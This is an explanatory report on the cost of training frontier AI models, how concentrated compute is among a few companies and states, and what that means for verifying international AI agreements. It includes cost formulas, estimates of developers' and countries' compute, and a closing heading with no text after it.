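# Training costs, the few actors able to build frontier AI, and what this means for international agreements

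## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. To train one, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a few companies can spend that much, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Many writers on AI governance infer that an international agreement on frontier AI would need few parties, which could check on one another by watching a small number of very large facilities.

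The UN Scientific Advisory Board's six-page brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, states nearly the whole argument. The board writes that frontier AI needs huge computing resources, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they are physical. Few companies hold these resources, so a verification system would need "buy-in from a smaller number of players". The board's reasons closely follow those in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who singled out computing hardware among the inputs to AI because outsiders can detect it, owners can deny others its use, regulators can count it, and very few firms make it.

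Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that having few key players "could make it easier for them to coordinate on responsible AI development", but that it also raises concerns about "a lack of public oversight for such a powerful technology". They made these points in the discussion section of a paper about costs and tested neither. The players they refer to are also mostly companies, whereas the parties to a treaty are states.

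### Five claims and the objections to them

Taken step by step, the argument makes five claims.

1. Training a frontier model takes very large sums of money. The objection is that any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach each year, so only the newest capabilities stay expensive.
2. Few actors can pay those sums. But others can follow without paying them, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
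3. Fewer parties reach agreement more easily. The few in question are rivals, however, and each may expect to gain more from being ahead than from a shared limit.
4. What these parties do is physically visible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the first check to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.
5. States could therefore negotiate limits on frontier AI and check that the others keep them. Yet locating a data centre does not reveal what its chips are calculating.

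Lower training costs would weaken several of these claims. If training a dangerous model took a tenth of the computing power it takes now, more actors could afford to do it, an agreement would need more parties, and the facility would be smaller and harder to find. The political difficulty in the third claim, however, would remain even if costs never fell.

### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as exposing the model to a large amount of data and adjusting its parameters. Developers begin with pre-training on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. They then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The final training run comes after the developers'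 experiments and produces the model they release. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions.

"Compute" can mean the hardware or an amount of calculation. The unit for the amount is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Speed is a separate quantity, FLOP/s, the number of such operations that a chip performs in a second. Heim and Koessler give an example: Nvidia's A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training compute is the total over the whole training process, on all the chips together. A common rule of thumb estimates it from the design of the model:

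training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers choose both numbers before they start, so they can estimate training compute in advance, which is one reason regulators like it as a measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or treaty obligation applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight billion people alive did one sum a second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to do that many.

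To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so at peak speed that site would pass the European threshold in about two hours. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, but the comparison shows how low the threshold, which lawmakers chose a few years ago, now is relative to the capacity of the largest sites.

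Developers use the same kinds of chip for training and for inference. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. Serving many users takes thousands, and inference as a whole uses more of the world's AI compute than training does. A data centre built to answer customers' questions can also train models, which makes it harder to infer from its size what its owner intends.

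### Why more compute has gone with more capability

The argument from cost assumes that a developer cannot reach the frontier without the largest amounts of compute. The main support for this is a set of empirical regularities known as scaling laws. They describe how a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text, changes as developers increase model size, data and training compute together. Loss tends to fall along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by roughly the same percentage. Developers can keep improving their models this way, but each further gain requires ten times as much compute as the last.

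Users and governments care about how well a model performs, not about its loss, so evidence on performance matters more. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They controlled for release period and developer. On average, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 per cent correct to about 69 per cent.

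Across all 809 models, compute accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores. At the frontier, it accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the best model at the end of the period took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model at the start. This evidence suggests that small developers can do well through skill but have not reached the frontier that way.

This result calls for some caution because it is a statistical association on one test, and its compute figures come from the rule of thumb above, which covers pre-training and leaves out most of what comes afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer when they answer. Both also take compute, so the shift mostly affects where developers use it, not whether they need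 it. Epoch AI still finds that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. Heim and Koessler add that compute is a "very crude proxy" for danger, because compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, each only imperfectly.

Besides scaling, developers can make algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in about two years. How much this matters for an agreement depends on what the agreement is meant to stop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, argues that if the concern is the highest capability at any given time, watching the actors with the most compute may be enough, because they can also use the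 better methods and stay ahead. If the concern is a fixed capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, the number of actors to watch grows as methods improve.

### Monitoring, verification and breakout

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party keeps its commitments. For example, the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, provided for no inspectors on the ground. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how each side instead verified the other's compliance by monitoring its weapons with satellites, and presumably with spies.

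Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own ways of observing another state from outside that state's territory. The arms control treaties depended on the term without defining it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that the negotiators defined far less important terms in great detail, and that neither side pressed for a definition of this one. Later treaties added declarations, in which each side reported the number, type and location of the weapons the treaty limited. The other side checked these reports by satellite and on-site inspection.

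No verification system detects every violation, so negotiators have to decide which violations it must detect and how soon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. This standard is meant to guard against breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks the agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before the others can react.

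For AI, the warning time depends on what the agreement limits. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so other states would have a long time to notice if one broke a limit on construction. A training run takes weeks or months, so they would have much less warning if a state used chips it already had for a prohibited run.

The missile treaties had another advantage: they counted launchers, which satellites could photograph directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. This is a serious objection to rules that limit what a model may be able to do, but a weaker one to rules that limit the number of chips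 in a building, because inspectors can count chips. Proposals to limit compute use chips as a stand-in for capability, so they are less effective where the number of chips is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Opinions differ on how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI. Baker considered only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and concluded that substantial preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones that states had managed before. That preparation includes research to develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing their users' secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also cites arms control as an encouraging precedent, because extreme shared risks led even rival powers to cooperate, but it reports that researchers have yet to examine many questions of implementation in any detail.

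### Developers, chip owners and states

An agreement on frontier AI would have to reach three kinds of actors: the developer that trains the model, the owner of the chips, and the state with jurisdiction over them. The developer and the chip owner are often different companies, since, as Sastry and colleagues note, renting computing power is more common than owning it. Google trains its models on its own chips, while OpenAI for years trained on Microsoft's. Companies that own very large data centres and rent out computing power, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Two states may be involved, because a developer based in one country can rent chips in another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting chips abroad as a way around some forms of verification.

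The board also describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company that owns the chips would check the notification before granting access to them. The government could go further and license developers, so that nobody without a licence could rent enough computing power to train such a model.

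Treaties bind states, but the spending on frontier AI is mostly private. The United States and the Soviet Union owned the missiles they agreed to limit, whereas a government that signed an AI agreement would be promising how companies will behave. It would need domestic law to make them declare their chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run. There is precedent for this, since nuclear non-proliferation agreements cover civilian nuclear energy as well as weapons. Baker lists the need to restrict both government and corporate activity among the challenges that AI treaties would probably share with them.

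The split between companies and states also makes it harder to say how few parties there would be. Several developers may answer to one government, which makes the number of signatories smaller than the number of firms. The number rises if developers rent chips in third countries. It also rises if the agreement tracks chips from the factory, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips and relies on the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A holdout is a state that is able to do what the agreement limits but has not joined it. Baker writes that for an agreement among a few leading countries to prevent harmful development elsewhere, the states outside it would have to be "sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked".

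## What it costs to train a frontier model

Published figures for the cost of a leading AI model range from under $6 million to tens of billions of dollars. Much of the range exists because people price different things, such as a single training run, a year of research or a data centre. A single run is the easiest to price, because anyone who knows its training compute needs only a few more numbers to estimate the cost.

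### Pricing a single run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn compute into dollars as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying a chip's peak speed, in operations per second, by its utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the number of operations it performs in an hour. Dividing the training compute by that number gives the number of chip-hours.

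Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the European Union's threshold, on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 35 per cent utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $0.8 billion. A cluster of 200,000 chips would finish in about 84 days. With 20,000 chips the run would cost the same but take a little over two years, and by then the model would be well behind the frontier. So a developer needs many chips at once, as well as the money to pay for the hours.

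Both the price and the utilisation are uncertain. Denain and Wu assumed prices between $1.50 and $3 and, for most kinds of training, utilisation between 15 and 35 per cent. Across those ranges the same run would cost the following, in billions of dollars:

| Utilisation | $1.50 per chip-hour | $2 per chip-hour | $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
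| 15% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The most expensive case costs nearly five times as much as the cheapest. The bottom row may be too pessimistic for H100s, because Denain and Wu chose their range for the H800, a version of the chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, uses chips much less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this work in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If utilisation were only 10 per cent across the whole example run, it would cost $2.8 billion at $2 an hour. Real runs mix both kinds of work, but as developers move compute into post-training, each FLOP costs them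 more and a compute threshold becomes a poorer guide to a run's cost.

The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in this example is illustrative. Developers of closed models, whose parameters stay private, rarely publish their training compute, and there seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Analysts sometimes work from the hardware instead. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since all three numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

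### Four sums that people confuse

"The cost of a model" can mean the amortised cost of the final training run, the compute bill for all research and development, the up-front price of the data centre, or staff pay.

Amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price that a run uses up, plus energy. Cottier and colleagues calculated the hardware part like this:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

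There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 reflects an assumption that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, or roughly a third of their value a year. An 84-day run would therefore use up about 7 per cent of its chips' initial value. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of hardware and energy at $40 million. They also priced runs at public rental rates and got results about twice as high on average, because developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements. By that ratio, the $0.8 billion run above would cost about $0.4 billion on chips the developer owned.

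The compute bill for research and development is larger than the bill for the final run alone, because developers first test ideas at small scale, use models to generate training data, and train models that they never release. Some runs also fail. Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that this work raised the total compute for a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. Later spending figures suggest that the multiple is often higher.

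Buying the hardware outright costs far more than using it for one run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the amortised figure. Sites have since grown much larger, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate comes from a stylised model of a site that an American hyperscaler owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 systems. With the purchase spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. It rises to about $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity matters much less, at roughly $0.6 billion a year under the model's assumptions about power.

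For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of total development cost if shares granted to employees are included, and 19 to 33 per cent if they are not. These estimates are rough because they assume that a typical contributor listed on each model's paper spent a fifth of their time on the model and earned $330,000 a year.

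Company accounts are more recent, but they cover whole businesses rather than single models. Figures compiled by Epoch AI for parts of 2025 show that staff made up about 15 per cent of spending at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent an estimated $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else.

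### The final run as a share of the whole

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-known case of people mistaking the cost of a final training run for the full cost of developing a model. When the Chinese company released V3 in December 2024, it put the cost of training at under $6 million. It used the formula above, multiplying about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said explicitly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with American companies' total spending on AI development and concluded that a frontier model now cost a few million dollars.

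The gap is smaller between final training runs alone, but even the low estimate for GPT-4.5, about $130 million, is more than twenty times DeepSeek's figure. V3 was cheap to train, but the cost of its final run is a poor guide to what DeepSeek had already spent learning how to train it.

Denain and Wu compared the difference at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research and development compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs with the formula. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

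| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent between four and ten times as much on research and development compute as on the training runs for their released models. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, since developers pay for most of the work before release. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying price, utilisation and any training compute figures they were unsure of.

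The error bars on these estimates are wide. Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu estimate that it probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, with a range of 6 to 24 per cent. They treat the 12 per cent figure as a lower bound because they could not remove what MiniMax spent on research for those models.

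The OpenAI figure has a different weakness. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute, the cost of which was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, total spending would have been $7 billion, and final runs would have accounted for about 7 per cent of it.

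The shares also measure spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. These problems are too small to overturn the main result, that final runs take a minority of the money, but they make it hard to explain the differences between the companies. A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher final-run share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not.

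For the largest developers, public accounts do not separate training from inference. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic's spending for all of 2023 was $433 million. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, the company reported $9.9 billion for the quarter in documents for its planned share listing. If training and research still took 60 per cent of compute spending, as in the 2025 figures, they would have cost about $6 billion in three months. The true share is probably lower, because the number of paying customers has grown quickly.

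### How fast the cost is growing

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. The amortised cost of training grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. On its current dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

The dashboard gives no method for the higher figure, but two of its other numbers are consistent with it. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, as already mentioned, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. Costs should therefore rise about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), which is close to 3.5. This check is rough because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023, and it assumes that utilisation stayed the same.

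The two growth rates may differ partly because the 2024 study reached further back and included systems that played games or made images, whereas the dashboard's compute trend covers language models since 2020. The study's figures for what Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, cost to make were also guesses, because Google did not sell them. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, growth rose to about threefold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The dashboard's 3.5 falls within that interval, so the two sources may disagree less than they seem to.

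The assumed growth rate makes a large difference to projected costs within a few years. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a training run at the start of 2027 would cost about $1.1 billion. At 3.5-fold a year, it would cost about $4.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost around $500 million. That falls between the roughly $310 million and $740 million that the two rates give for that month, though the estimates may not use the same accounting.

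Neither trend predicts the cost of the next model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. New post-training methods had made it possible to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. As a rough illustration, $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training could now match the results of $200 million of pre-training. But OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Under a treaty that counted only the FLOP in final training runs, OpenAI's compute use would have appeared to fall while this spending nearly doubled.

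Company budgets are a steadier indicator. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The dashboard's growth rate for training runs falls between the two. These budgets include inference, so part of their growth comes from serving customers rather than from research.

### Which sum keeps others out

The cost of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run depends heavily on what is counted. Renting the chips costs $0.8 billion. If the run used between 10 and 23 per cent of the developer's research and development compute, as at the three companies above, all of that compute would cost between $3.5 billion and $8 billion. Buying enough hardware for the run would cost very roughly $5 billion, assuming a $38 billion site holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as the largest known data centre does. Staff costs are additional.

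Cottier and colleagues regard the price of acquiring the hardware as the better measure of the barrier to entry, because someone has to pay it before training starts. They are right about a company that builds its own data centres, and about a state that wants a frontier model without depending on foreign cloud providers. Such a state would also have to pay for the research programme.

A developer can avoid the up-front price by renting compute, as OpenAI has long done. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. For developers that rent, the barriers are research and development costs and the long contracts that cloud providers want for so many chips.

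Anthropic has committed to spend far more money than it holds. By The Tribune's account, it had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases for computing and infrastructure, roughly half of it due before December 2030. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* adds that about $70 billion falls due within twelve months and that the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It could rent for shorter periods, but it told investors that the $5 billion of short-term capacity it took on in the third quarter cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year agreements.

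A newcomer without Anthropic's revenue would struggle to get such contracts. But matching an existing model would be considerably easier than building a leading one, because the newcomer could skip many of the experiments and its costs would be closer to those of a single run.

### Whether the money could run out

Hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres with cash from their operations. Epoch AI used company filings to track that cash and capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash from operations grew about 23 per cent a year and capital spending about 70 per cent. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft would be the last to reach it, in 2028. Amazon was close. The Next Web (2026) reported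 that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $1.2 billion over twelve months, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

A company that crosses that line can keep building. All five remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But they need money from savings, loans or new shareholders to keep increasing their spending, which gives investors a say in how fast frontier AI advances.

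Investors have so far been willing to finance this spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got the use of nearly $50 billion of chips and buildings. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. In the larger deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips, and Broadcom, a chip company that profits from TPU sales, covers most of the remaining loss. Similar arrangements raised another $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

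The interest rates give some idea of how much the lenders trusted Anthropic itself. The lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the chip loan, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not support. The gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the supported lenders are also repaid first. Still, investors lent billions on little more than Anthropic's contract and the resale value of the chips.

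Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. The evidence supports that for the biggest developers in early and mid-2026, but it comes only from Anthropic, at a time when its revenue was rising extraordinarily fast. Most of the debt is also guaranteed by suppliers that earn money from the same boom. If demand for AI disappointed, Anthropic's income, the value of its chips and the business of its guarantors could all fall together. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said misjudging the growth of demand by a single year could bankrupt the company.

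*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide sell-off in AI shares and higher borrowing costs in the autumn, and some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to making an operating loss. Yet lenders were still supplying money. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom announced another chip-leasing deal, worth $63 billion.

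According to Epoch AI's dashboard, current trends appear set to continue through 2030, but the faster growth in cost would be difficult to finance for that long. If the cost of a training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $4.7 billion in early 2027 to $200 billion by early 2030. If final runs used a tenth of research and development compute, one developer would then be spending $2 trillion a year. Under the slower trend, a run would cost about $15 billion by then, which several companies could plausibly finance.

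Developers can grow somewhat without more chips being made, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Once they have used that compute, their growth would depend on faster chip production. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes. Financing could therefore slow developers' growth well before 2030 unless AI earns far more than it does now. If growth slowed, the frontier would advance more slowly while followers' costs kept falling, so more actors would probably catch up.

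## Which companies and states can pay

A count of the actors able to build frontier AI can cover the companies that develop models, the companies that own the chips, or the states with jurisdiction over those companies. The three counts differ, and an agreement might need cooperation from all three groups.

### Developers

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents and made rougher estimates for four other developers from financial filings, analysts' figures and its own studies of data centres. The totals cover research, training and inference.

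| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab are the least certain, because it is unclear how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI, advertising and, at Google, cloud customers. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run priced above would take 84 days on 200,000 chips, and even SpaceXAI had about three times that many.

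These estimates leave out Chinese developers, so evidence of what they can spend comes from scattered reports. China's big technology companies have plenty of money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would invest a total of about $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for the five American hyperscalers. The projection is second-hand and covers more than AI chips, but the Chinese total is about twice what OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year. ByteDance may already own and use a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that the site will reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, about as much as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2024.

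China's specialist AI companies have much less to spend. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent under $250 million on a year's research and development compute. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode (2026), it intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

The best-known European developer is Mistral, in France. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) named it with xAI and Inflection among the newcomers that had joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in training frontier models. Of those three, only xAI had compute on the scale shown in the table by the end of 2025. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a funding round led by ASML, enough to pay for about two weeks of compute at OpenAI's planned rate of spending for 2026.

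### Chip owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Only Google and Meta are also among the five developers above. Together the two lists contain eight companies, all American.

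Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, a government could enforce a limit on either company through the cloud providers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to technology companies without strict legal criteria, although investors or joint ventures may own part of the hardware, as with the company that leases TPUs to Anthropic. It also counts chips that suppliers have delivered but data centres have not yet switched on. These issues are unlikely to change the overall picture, but a treaty that placed duties on "owners" would have to define the term more carefully.

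### The United States, China and everyone else

AI compute is just as concentrated by location. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The rest of the world has about 18 per cent, less than Google alone owns. American companies own some of that 18 per cent, because hyperscalers often build data centres abroad.

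Published estimates of China's share range from about 5 to about 15 per cent, mainly because they count different things at different times.

| China's share | What the estimate counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 |
| About 8–10% | The same, with a median estimate of smuggled chips added | End of 2025 |
| About 10% | Chips located in China, including Chinese-made ones | 2022 to 2026 |
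| About 15% | An earlier Epoch AI estimate | Cited in November 2025 |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Adding these chips gives the figure in the second row, which is close to the location figure in the third, although the two use different methods. The 90 per cent interval for smuggling is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what fraction of it investigators and journalists detect. At the top of that interval, China's share would be about 13 per cent.

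*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited the 15 per cent figure without saying how Epoch AI reached it. The figure's age explains part of the difference, since the share that Chinese companies own has fallen over time. Differences in which sites were counted may explain more. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI data up to July 2025, warned that the Chinese figures included only verified systems and were lower bounds. A partial list of sites can overstate or understate a country's share, depending on which countries' sites are missing.

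None of the four rows includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million were in foreign clouds. If the world's stock triples during 2026, as it did in 2025, China's total would be about 13 per cent of it in the middle of the year or 8 per cent at the end. By all of these estimates, the United States has several times as much compute as China.

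Huawei began clearing land at its Horinger site, also in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023 and had three buildings in operation by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion and its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest data centre, in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but the American sites will also have grown by then.

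Horinger is also expensive for its computing power, at nearly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. That is about three times the rough $25,000 used in the earlier estimate for buying a frontier cluster. The chips are part of the reason. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, and cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same electricity.

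At the utilisation assumed earlier, Horinger could still complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about seven months. Huawei's chips would probably take longer because, as Epoch AI notes, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. China is well behind in training the largest models, but it has enough compute to exceed many of the limits an agreement might set. An agreement without China would therefore leave out a capable developer, even if China's share were only 5 per cent.

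### What keeps the others out

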